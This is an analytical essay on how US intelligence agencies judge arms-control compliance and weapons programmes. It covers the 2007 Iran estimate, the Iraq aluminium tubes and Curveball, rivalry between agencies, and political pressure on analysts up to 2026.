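Like Bush, Sharon Squassoni suspected that Iraq had also affected the finding. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2007, she saw the estimate as a backlash against the 2002 estimate on Iraq and the 2005 one on Iran. She noted that the agencies no longer assumed that Iran wanted nuclear weapons. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the public summary left out the evidence behind the reversal.

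Fingar replied that the judgment changed because the information changed. He is unlikely to have felt guilty about Iraq, since in 2002 he worked at the State Department's intelligence bureau, which The Nation's *Giving Neocons the Fingar* credits with getting Iraq mostly right. But we can infer little from this about the CIA, whose analysts had a large part in the Iran estimate and had more to feel guilty about.

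The timing is better evidence. The inquiries into Iraq had done most of their damage by the spring of 2005, but that May the agencies still gave an alarming judgment of Iran with high confidence. In June 2007, after the reforms, they were about to repeat it. If embarrassment over Iraq had been enough to change their minds, it should have done so by then, but they changed them only when new intelligence arrived. The memory of Iraq may still have made them more willing to believe reassuring reports, though their checks for disinformation suggest that they were wary of those too.

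If the agencies had overcorrected after Iraq, they would probably have softened their other judgments about Iran too, and they mostly did not. They thought Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, much the same timetable as in 2005. They had become more confident that Iran had run a secret weapons programme before 2003. They also kept a low-confidence judgment that Iran had "probably" imported some material usable in a weapon. Analysts determined to avoid another false alarm would have had good reason to drop such a weakly supported claim.

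The agencies also did not overcorrect when they stopped assuming that Iran wanted a bomb. They did not assume the opposite, and they admitted that they did not know what Iran intended. In 2002 they had never seriously considered that Iraq might have disarmed, so examining both possibilities for Iran in 2007 was an improvement in method.

The journalist Gareth Porter makes the opposite accusation, that the agencies had been too hard on Iran all along. He argues that in 2001 and 2005 they reversed the burden of proof and concluded without hard evidence that Iran had a secret weapons programme. If he is right about 2005, the 2007 finding partly corrected an earlier false alarm.

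The most direct test would compare hit rates and false-alarm rates before and after the reforms. If analysts had learned, they would make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other, and an increase in the other kind would point to overcorrection. But nuclear cases are too rare for this test. Even if the hit rate rose from 50% to 84%, a researcher would need roughly 30 known violators from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. For a single estimate, the best available evidence is when the judgment changed, which other judgments changed with it, and whether analysts checked reassuring reports as strictly as alarming ones.

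### What later evidence showed

The dispute after 2007 was more about what Iran did after 2003 than about whether it had stopped its nuclear weapons programme that year. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said it was "apparently true" that Iran had stopped for a time in 2003, but judged that it had since resumed (Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, 2007). Barak had no reason to compensate for the American mistake over Iraq, so his agreement about 2003 supports the US finding.

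In 2010, however, the IAEA reported that weapons-related work had apparently continued "beyond 2004", according to a New York Times article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *What Will It Take to Kill the 2007 National “Intelligence” Estimate*. In November 2011, a longer IAEA report described a structured programme before the end of 2003 and indications that some activities had continued afterwards and might still be going on. US officials continued to endorse the estimate's main conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010) records that they were doing so in summer 2010, and Treverton traces similar statements into early 2012.

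In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA found that Iran had carried out work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device in a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. It found that some work took place after that, but did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents described a project called Amad to build a small number of warheads, and plans made in 2003 to close it while covertly continuing some of the work elsewhere. Iran dismissed the archive as a fabrication. If the documents are genuine, Porter was wrong to doubt that Iran had had a weapons programme. They also support the claim that something important changed in 2003. Israel had no reason to invent that change,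 because it wanted to show that Iran had never given up pursuing nuclear weapons. But the archive deals mainly with the years before the change, so it is weaker evidence about what followed.

By this evidence, the agencies were right that Iran ended its organized weapons programme in 2003. They were too categorical in calling this a halt, because their definition of the programme covered weapon design work in general and some relevant studies appear to have continued. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were the most accurate, because they had only moderate confidence that everything had stopped. The error was much smaller than the one over Iraq. Fingar's later essay *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* reported that the agencies had re-examined and confirmed the main findings several times in twelve years. Those reviews are weaker evidence than the IAEA's findings because the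 agencies were checking their own work, although the IAEA had also relied partly on intelligence from governments.

The agencies were less convincing about why Iran stopped. They had high confidence that Iran was mainly responding to the exposure of its secret work and the pressure that followed. Henry Kissinger pointed out that the United States had invaded Iraq the same year, which could also have frightened Iran's leaders. Both explanations fit the date, and the agencies did not explain in the public key judgments how they chose between them.

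### Judging Iran after two wars

US intelligence agencies maintained the core of the 2007 finding until the first of the recent wars. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the programme suspended in 2003, according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026). President Trump rejected this assessment, and Israeli officials argued that Iran had advanced towards a weapon. That June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites.

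They went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei. In written testimony that March, Gabbard stated that Iran had made no effort since the 2025 strikes to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). In her spoken remarks, which her office published as *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. Both statements could be true, because that infrastructure includes more than enrichment plants, but they give very different impressions.

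By July the agencies had come to believe that Iran's new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, was far more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been, according to a New York Times report extracted in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026). In 2007 they had explicitly assumed that Iran's leadership would keep similar goals, and had warned that a decision to give up nuclear weapons was "inherently reversible", so a new leader is a legitimate reason to revise the judgment.

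The evidence for the new judgment is thinner, though. Ynetnews' *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) notes that much of the intelligence on his views dates from before the war. Being interested in a weapon is also different from deciding to build one. According to Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026), the agencies had reportedly warned before the war that killing his father could speed up Iran's pursuit of a bomb. They may have been right, but analysts who have made such a prediction need to avoid reading ambiguous reports as confirmation of it.

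Inspectors cannot yet settle the question. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and the IAEA could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began.

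At an IAEA meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

Iran's refusal is a serious problem for the IAEA but weak evidence of a weapons programme. A government building a bomb would almost certainly keep inspectors out, but one that was not might do the same for fear of helping its enemies choose targets. If an analyst puts the chance of a refusal at 95% in the first case and 80% in the second, the refusal would raise a 30% probability of a weapons programme only to about 34%.

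The loss of access also makes it harder to tell whether Iran has a weapons programme, as it did with Iraq after 1998. Until inspectors return or other good evidence appears, US analysts can reduce their risk of missing a programme mainly by accepting a greater risk of a false alarm.

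## How do rivalry and separation between agencies distort findings?

US agencies share much of their evidence about other countries' weapons, yet they often disagree about what it shows. In 1987 six of them split evenly over whether Soviet nuclear tests had probably broken a treaty. In 2002 a majority of agencies overruled the government's centrifuge specialists on the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

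### Why agencies disagree

Agencies employ different specialists, who notice different things. The Energy Department has the government's nuclear laboratories, the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center studies conventional weapons, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) has a reputation for reading foreign media closely. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* (Kahl, 2024), a master's thesis on disputes between US agencies, summarizes work by the political scientist Robert Schub. Schub argues that the State Department tells leaders more about an adversary's politics and expresses more uncertainty than other parts of the government.

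Agencies also have different missions. Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, argues in *How Politics Trump Intel in the US-Russia Nuke Treaty Pullout* (The American Conservative) that analysts who track the spread of weapons can act on suspicion, while those who monitor a treaty need to be highly certain. The CIA had a separate staff for each task until 2001, when it merged them into a centre called WINPAC. Ritter blames the merger for later failures. WINPAC did make serious mistakes over Iraq, but so did military agencies that were not affected by the merger.

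The people an agency serves affect which errors it fears most. Military intelligence serves commanders whose troops may face a weapon that analysts missed. The State Department's regional bureaus need good relations with the suspected government. *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008) says that these bureaus will often oppose criticizing Russia over a treaty for this reason. Two agencies that agree on the probability of a violation may therefore set different thresholds for alleging one. If one reports only "violation" and the other only "no violation", their reader will think they disagree about the facts.

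### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter and made of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. Iraq wanted them anodized, which protects against corrosion, and made to tight tolerances, meaning each tube could differ only slightly from the specified measurements.

The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges. A rotor spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects nearer the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. According to The New York Times, a junior CIA analyst first championed this theory in April 2001. The Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket 81 millimetres across.

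The Energy Department's specialists argued that the tubes were too narrow and too thick-walled to make good rotors. The CIA answered that the tubes resembled two old centrifuge designs, and that Iraq had built aluminium rotors with walls more than 3 millimetres thick before 1991. The Energy Department replied that one of those designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

The CIA asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, to test the tubes. The WMD Commission reports that the laboratory found that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, but inefficiently. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 war could do four to five times as much work as one made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the tube centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. Energy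 pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run that many. An army that fires rockets in large numbers has a more obvious use for that many tubes.

Iraq might have wanted the tubes for centrifuges even though they were inefficient for that purpose. Before 1991, experts had dismissed electromagnetic separation as too inefficient for Iraq, which was using it. CIA analysts sensibly concluded from this mistake that Iraq would build the centrifuge it could make, even if a better design existed.

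There was much better evidence for the rocket theory. In 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors that it used the same alloy for its Nasser 81 rocket, and the tubes it was seeking had exactly the same dimensions as the rocket's, including the wall thickness. The Department of Energy had circulated those dimensions within the government in August 2001.

CIA analysts suggested that the rocket was a cover story, which made the tubes' match with it much weaker evidence against centrifuges. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that the tubes were for centrifuges. Tubes made for the rocket would certainly match its dimensions. If centrifuge tubes had only a 5% chance of matching them too, the match would lower the analyst's confidence from 80% to about 17%. But if the analyst thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq would copy the rocket's dimensions to disguise centrifuge tubes, that confidence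 would fall only to about 67%. After the war, the head of Iraq's former enrichment programme said that such a disguise would have been little use, because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

The tight tolerances were harder to explain because they seemed excessive for a simple rocket. Energy noted that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's design, and that the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications to improve the rocket's accuracy, and partly to look effective to a demanding boss. The group noted some inconsistencies, because Iraq had also accepted lower-quality tubes made at home, but concluded that the rocket programme best explained the purchases.

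### How the specialists lost the argument

Before the agencies issue a National Intelligence Estimate, their representatives meet to argue over a draft. An agency that cannot accept the majority's wording can record a dissent, often in a footnote. The agencies took these positions in the October 2002 estimate:

| Agency | The tubes | Iraq's nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | For centrifuges | Iraq was rebuilding it |
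| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Agreed with the CIA | Iraq was rebuilding it |
| Energy Department | Probably for rockets | Iraq was rebuilding it |
| INR | Probably for rockets | No compelling case; at most a limited effort |

The four-to-two split between agencies was a poor guide to how much technical evidence supported each view, because the agencies had not each tested the tubes independently. Among the four, the National Security Agency intercepts communications and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies images, so neither was an obvious authority on rotors. On the other side, INR was supporting an assessment by Energy's specialists.

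The CIA also had support from specialists who were wrong about their own subject. In September 2002 the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the national authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket. They said they had not received Energy's reports and had no access to the inspectors' information. The centre later conceded that lightweight rockets typically use the tubes' alloy. Its mistake made the CIA more confident, because if the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, centrifuges became the most likely remaining use.

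A CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Instead it paid contractors to spin the tubes, and one tube reached 60,000 revolutions a minute in the first test. In January 2003 the contractors reported that the tubes seemed too weak. They issued a correction after the CIA questioned their method, but the Department of Energy did not believe it. Even a perfect test would have shown only that the tubes could serve as rotors, which all the agencies already accepted. It would have revealed little about what Iraq wanted them for.

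### What happened to the dissent

Readers can learn from a dissenting footnote that informed people read the evidence differently. But the footnote also lets the majority leave its own text unchanged, and it is easily lost when someone shortens the document. Powers, a journalist who wrote about the Senate's inquiry, complained that the estimate's main text mentioned the Energy and INR dissent, but the dissent itself appeared sixty pages later.

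A summary can also mention a dissent and still hide its importance. A CIA assessment said that "some" in the intelligence agencies thought rockets and other conventional weapons were a more likely use, but it identified the Army centre, which disagreed with them, as the "national experts". Readers could not tell that "some" included the government's main nuclear specialists.

The dissent did reach the White House. National Journal (2006) reported that the one-page summary for President Bush mentioned both Energy's and State's dissents about the tubes. According to The New York Times, the staff of Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had heard of the Energy experts' doubts almost a year before she publicly warned of a "mushroom cloud" in September 2002. Kerr notes that officials played down the dissents when they cited the tubes in public. Putting the footnote on the first page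 might have helped members of Congress, but it would not have told the president's advisers anything new.

Governments cannot assume that dissenters are right. Energy was right about the tubes but wrongly accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other purchases, the reassembly of Iraq's nuclear staff and a report, later discredited, that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Its representative told the WMD Commission that nobody had put pressure on the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding. INR did better on the nuclear programme, but no agency, including INR, dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 1961 the Air Force dissented on Soviet missiles, and its forecast was more than twice the number later deployed.

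A dissent is useful because it can identify a question that someone could answer. Here the two sides disagreed about whether the tubes suited an Iraqi rocket, and anyone with the rocket's measurements could have checked. In its 1980 dissent over Sverdlovsk, the State Department likewise picked out the weakest part of the majority's finding. Managers lose this benefit if they only count the agencies on each side or merely footnote each dissent.

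### Curveball and stovepiping

Critics of intelligence agencies use "stovepiping" to mean that agencies keep information in separate channels, so people who need it never see it. They also use it to mean that raw reports go straight to policymakers without proper vetting. Both happened with Curveball, the Iraqi engineer who invented an account of mobile biological weapons plants.

Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let Americans question him. It passed its notes to the Defense Department's human intelligence service, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency. That service distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials saw the service as a "conduit" and thought analysts were responsible for deciding whether a source was reliable. But the analysts had never met him and could judge only whether his story was consistent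 and technically plausible. So nobody in the American government had properly checked who he was or how he knew what he claimed, even though his information was reaching senior policymakers by spring 2000.

CIA analysts did review his claims, so this was not purely a case of raw reporting. The agencies called him "credible" in the 2002 estimate, apparently meaning that the plants he described could work, but most readers would have thought the agencies trusted the man himself. The estimate also attributed its claims about the mobile plants to multiple sources, although the others had supplied only one report each. One of those sources later retracted his story, and another was already known to be a fabricator.

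Warnings about Curveball stopped at several points:

- In May 2000 an American official who managed to meet him noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English. The foreign service had said that he could not speak it.
- In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true.
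- That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator. The representative added that his service would deny this if anyone asked officially.

CIA officers shared the early warnings about Curveball with their agency's own biological weapons analysts, but did not share the reports of his erratic behaviour with analysts outside the agency. The division chief passed on what he had heard at lunch but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other good sources. Most of the people relying on Curveball were unaware of the doubts about him, and those who had doubts did not know how much depended on him.

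When the two sides did meet, in December 2002, an officer from the division argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, and a WINPAC analyst defended his reporting as detailed, accurate and corroborated. The aide who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst as the "master" of the case and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell, who had not heard of the doubts, used Curveball's claims at the United Nations. The division chief later said he had warned CIA director George Tenet and Tenet's deputy. The deputy said he did not remember a warning, and Tenet said he and the division chief had not discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission found that the criticism became weaker as people passed it up through the agency and when they put it in writing.

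When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain why satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that his mobile plants supposedly took. CIA analysts had known about the wall since 2001 and had speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive satellites. Better sharing of intelligence would have given more people a chance to object, but it would not have been enough by itself, because the best-informed analysts were also Curveball's strongest defenders.

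The agencies handled the other fabricator's reporting even more carelessly. The Defense Department's service issued a warning about him in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognize that the report was his. One of the service's officials attended two meetings to prepare Powell's speech without realizing that the speech used this source.

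Separation between departments also delayed scrutiny of papers describing a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. An Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the State Department passed them to parts of the CIA, which kept no copies because the papers had come through another department's channel. That month, INR warned the other agencies that it doubted the papers were genuine. WINPAC's analysts did not obtain copies until months later. When the IAEA received the papers, it quickly saw that they were forgeries. One dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

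### Who should judge compliance?

From 1961 to 1999 the United States had a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which negotiated treaties and took a leading part in deciding whether other countries were complying with them. The CIA's arms control staff supplied it with evidence. ACDA's founders wanted it outside the State Department because they expected the department to put good relations ahead of arms control. Graham, a former senior ACDA official, thinks this independence made the agency more willing to raise violations.

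An agency's job does not determine its findings, even though negotiators have a stake in their treaties. If another country cheats, they may look naive, and a public accusation may wreck the next round of talks. Yet in 1987 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was among the agencies that believed the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit on nuclear tests, while the State Department and the CIA did not. This one case does not show that negotiators are impartial.

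ACDA lost its independence in a political bargain. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted the agency abolished and could hold up approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. ACDA became part of the State Department on April 1, 1999. Before the merger, its director could take a dispute to the president. Afterward, the under secretary responsible for arms control had to write to the president through the secretary of state, who could add comments.

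Congress did not want the department's treaty negotiators to treat compliance as a minor concern, so it required a separate verification bureau, which opened in February 2000. Its first head, Owen Sheaks, had been acting head of ACDA's verification bureau (U.S. Government Manual, 1998). Some of the same people therefore still judged compliance, and they gained some distance from the negotiators, but they now worked for a department whose main business was relations with the governments they were judging.

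The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inspection* (2004) credits the new bureau with the independent voice that Congress wanted. But its inspectors also found signs of the danger that a unit whose purpose is to find violations may become too ready to see them. The bureau, then under Paula DeSutter, read nuclear treaties relatively strictly. It had almost stopped using INR's analysis and was writing its own. Its leaders said INR had not given them enough support, and the inspectors agreed that INR had too few staff for the task. But several of the bureau's staff said they had no training as intelligence analysts, and other bureaus questioned the quality of their work. Some employees also questioned DeSutter's willingness to tolerate dissent. None of this proves that any particular finding was false.

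The inspectors noticed another conflict of interest in Libya, which had agreed in December 2003 to give up its banned weapons. The bureau's staff were helping to remove the weapons and would then report on whether Libya had kept its word and whether their own checks had been good enough. The inspectors wrote that nobody would accept the arms control bureau doing both jobs.

Later reorganizations brought these tasks closer together. In 2005, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, the George W. Bush administration also made the verification bureau responsible for implementing agreements. There is little evidence about whether such changes improved the bureau's judgments. In 2009 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the State Department could not show that the restructuring had met all its aims, because the department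 had not defined them clearly or chosen ways to measure them.

Separating the people who negotiate treaties from those who judge compliance can remove one conflict of interest, but an administration can still appoint people who favour or oppose treaties to judge compliance. Graham wrote that ACDA's effectiveness had always depended on its director's relationships with the president and other senior officials. He thought the arrangement after 1999 might have worked if the Bush administration had appointed people committed to arms control. Opponents of arms control would have chosen different people, and either choice could have affected how the bureau interpreted ambiguous cases.

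## When does political pressure change the finding?

Presidents can influence compliance judgments by choosing who makes them or by pressuring the analysts already in the job. Politicization occurs when what policymakers want shapes an analytic judgment, openly or not. It is hard to prove because an analyst who gives in to pressure may write the same report as one who makes an honest mistake.

### How pressure reaches analysts

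Direct orders are the easiest kind of pressure to recognize and perhaps the rarest. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, gives two examples in *What They Want to Hear*. In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam to show progress, over the objection of a CIA analyst. In Baghdad in 2005, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told Curlee to print the rest for a call with the president.

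More often, officials ask questions. Asking an analyst to recheck a judgment is legitimate and can improve it. But if officials send back only the judgments they dislike, analysts will correct more mistakes in those than in the judgments officials like. Officials can also bias the work through what they request. An agency that receives 20 requests for evidence of a violation and none for evidence of compliance will produce a thick file on violations, even if every page in it is accurate.

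Analysts learn from promotions and dismissals which conclusions are safe, and some then censor themselves. Jennifer Glaudemans, who analysed Soviet policy for the CIA, compared politicization to fog, which affects how people behave even though nobody can hold it.

Policymakers can also misuse a sound report without pressuring the analysts, as officials did in 2002 when they cited Iraq's aluminium tubes and played down the dissents. The analysts' finding does not change, but the public and other governments hear a different one.

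### When do leaders apply pressure?

The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in the book *Fixing the Facts* that politicization usually begins with overselling. A leader stakes their credibility on a public claim about a threat and then needs the intelligence to match. Leaders need that support most when their policy faces strong opposition at home.

Overselling can produce either kind of error. Leaders want evidence that supports what they have promised, which means violations if they called a war necessary and compliance if they said an agreement was working. Rovner (2015) applied this argument to the nuclear deal with Iran in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*. The Obama administration had told the public that US intelligence could detect Iranian cheating. Rovner warned that if the agencies did detect cheating, officials would be tempted to press them for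 a more convenient finding.

Under political pressure, intelligence chiefs might tone down a conclusion to keep their influence on other issues, which Rovner calls "soft politicization". In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted the Senate to approve a missile-defence system, and it pressed Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, to exaggerate the abilities of a new Soviet missile. Many analysts were sceptical, but Helms made sure that the published estimates agreed with the administration. He later said he was "not prepared to stake the Agency's entire position on this one issue". The White House increasingly excluded the agencies anyway, and Nixon fired Helms in 1972.

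Rovner concludes from this episode and from George Tenet's support for the case against Iraq that directors do not gain influence by yielding to political pressure. Two failures are weak evidence, because outsiders might never hear of a director who softened a finding and kept the president's trust. Nobody knows, either, how Nixon would have treated a director who refused.

### Telling politicization from honest error

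A false finding that suits the government could still be an honest mistake. Investigators can check whether the judgment changed after officials complained, even though there was no new evidence. They can compare drafts to see whether managers demanded more proof for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones. They can check whether analysts outside the government's reach, such as those in foreign services, made the same mistake from the same evidence. If they did, pressure is less likely to be the cause.

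When the people who ask for a finding press analysts to report a violation, such a report also becomes weaker evidence, while a report of no violation can become stronger evidence. Suppose the probability of a violation is 30% before the analysts report, and that analysts free of pressure report a violation in 90% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent ones. Their report of a violation raises the probability to 79%. If pressure leads them to report a violation in 98% of guilty cases and 60% of innocent ones, the same report raises it only to 41%. A report of no violation lowers the probability to about 5% if the analysts are free of pressure, and to 2% if they are under pressure.

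### The Gates hearings of 1991

Robert Gates ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986 under William Casey, a director with strong views on the Soviet Union. When President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates to lead the agency in 1991, several former analysts accused him of having slanted its work. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991) sets out the charges and the replies. To investigate the charges, the committee interviewed about 80 analysts and examined several hundred documents.

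The main accuser was Melvin Goodman, a former manager in the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis. He defined politicization as systematically slanting analysis to serve policy. This included imposing judgments the evidence did not support, suppressing inconvenient intelligence, and rewarding compliant analysts through personnel decisions.

Gates answered 20 of Goodman's points. In *Nomination of Robert M. Gates* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1992), he testified that internal reviews had repeatedly found analysts who believed reports were being slanted, but no evidence of slanting in the reports themselves. When he asked analysts whether anyone had distorted their own work, they almost always said no, but said they had heard of it happening in the next branch. He thought analysts often blamed politics when a manager rejected a weak draft. He pointed out that the CIA had published assessments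 the Reagan administration disliked, including some on arms control.

Several of Goodman's charges were disputed or weakly supported. He said that Gates had rewritten the main findings of a 1985 paper on whether Moscow was behind the shooting of Pope John Paul II, but people who wrote and managed the paper swore that Gates had not. Goodman also accused Gates of introducing the claim, part of the yellow rain affair, that Soviet forces used lethal chemicals in Afghanistan. He then conceded that he had no first-hand knowledge of Gates's involvement. Gates replied that the CIA's weapons analysts had reached that conclusion themselves and sent it up to their superiors. If so, the allegation did not result from pressure by Gates.

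Another charge was that the CIA had inflated Soviet aircraft losses in Afghanistan. In 1988 its analysts concluded that earlier figures had been 40 to 55% too high. But two offices had been arguing for years over which sources to count, so this could easily have been an honest mistake.

The evidence was stronger for a May 1985 special estimate on Iran. Analysts covering the Soviet Union wrote a draft that dismissed the idea that Moscow would try to exploit Iran's need for arms. Graham Fuller, the officer in charge of the estimate, thought the draft too complacent and rewrote it. When the analysts objected, he told them that Gates supported him. Fuller apologized at the hearings for this "form of hardball". Gates said that he had preferred Fuller's version but had not told Fuller to use his name, and that every agency had approved the estimate. He accepted that the estimate had been wrong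 about how unstable Iran was.

Goodman's side and Gates could both have been describing the office accurately. Wayne Limberg, a former branch chief, said he had more than once had to persuade analysts to write a paper they were convinced Gates would never release. If analysts don't write a paper for that reason, a reviewer will find no altered draft. Gates acknowledged that Casey's strong opinions had contributed to the impression that policy was driving analysis.

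Even if Gates applied pressure, it did not necessarily make the analysis worse. Fuller believed that the Soviet office took too benign a view of Moscow's aims in the developing world, and another analyst, Kay Oliver, argued that analysts themselves can slant their work to counter a policy they dislike. The committee endorsed Gates by 11 votes to 4.

### Did officials put pressure on the Iraq analysts?

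The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and the WMD Commission in 2005 both found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, replied in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that asking analysts whether anyone had pressed them to change their judgments would reveal only the crudest pressure.

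In Pillar's account, political pressure worked mainly through officials' questions. They kept requesting more material on links between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, so analysts spent more time on the subject than the evidence justified. Analysts also knew the government was heading for war, and he thought many would unconsciously shift their judgments to support it.

Pillar and the inquiries do not directly contradict each other, because analysts can give honest answers to a biased set of questions. But Pillar's argument explains the focus on al-Qaeda better than it explains the mistake about weapons. The suspicion of Iraq and the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges both predated the campaign for war, and intelligence services in countries that opposed the war shared the suspicion.

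As Jervis suspected, political pressure better explains why the agencies did not reassess their conclusions once inspectors were finding nothing. Nobody in power asked whether the inspections had changed the assessment, and that was enough without any official telling analysts to ignore them.

### Dismissals and disputed findings in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent example of pressure on analysts comes from outside arms control. In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who sent the request from the White House, says its wording nearly matched the legal test in the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. The council concluded that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang. According to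 AEI, a think tank, the council reached that conclusion about three weeks before President Trump invoked the act on the opposite premise.

Curlee writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the finding. Collins did not change it. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed him and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. A spokesperson told The Hill that Gabbard was working to "end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community" (*Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*). Gabbard's office also said the two had opposed Trump, but WOKV reported that it offered no examples.

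If the office had evidence that Collins and Langan-Riekhof had slanted their work, dismissing them could have been justified. Without any examples of slanted work, the request to rethink the finding and the later dismissals are good evidence of pressure. The pressure did not change this finding, but it may affect what their successors are willing to write.

The next month, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged in a preliminary assessment that American strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" its main sites. Officials replied that the assessment was early and that the agency had low confidence in it. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said newer intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair. Different agencies can reach different conclusions so soon after an attack, and the administration had a fair point about the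 low confidence.

In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, without giving a detailed public explanation. Curlee says the administration fired him because of the damage assessments. The timing supports this claim, but less strongly than in the Venezuelan case, because the administration was removing other senior officers for various reasons.

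Trump earlier rejected the agencies' judgment that Iran was not building a bomb. Presidents are entitled to disagree with their analysts, and the agencies kept to their finding, so his rejection was not in itself politicization.

The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and some of its criticisms have substance. Ratcliffe ordered a review of the agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. Curlee, a critic of the administration, accepts that the review found real problems with the assessment, including a rushed timetable and an unverified dossier that was included over senior analysts' objections. But she notes that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had supported the original assessment.

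In July 2026 the White House bypassed the analysts and published raw intelligence to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not try to affect the result. One of the released CIA notes had no date, no named office and no description of its sources. A government could use raw intelligence in the same way to accuse another of breaking a treaty, and outsiders would have little basis for judging the evidence.

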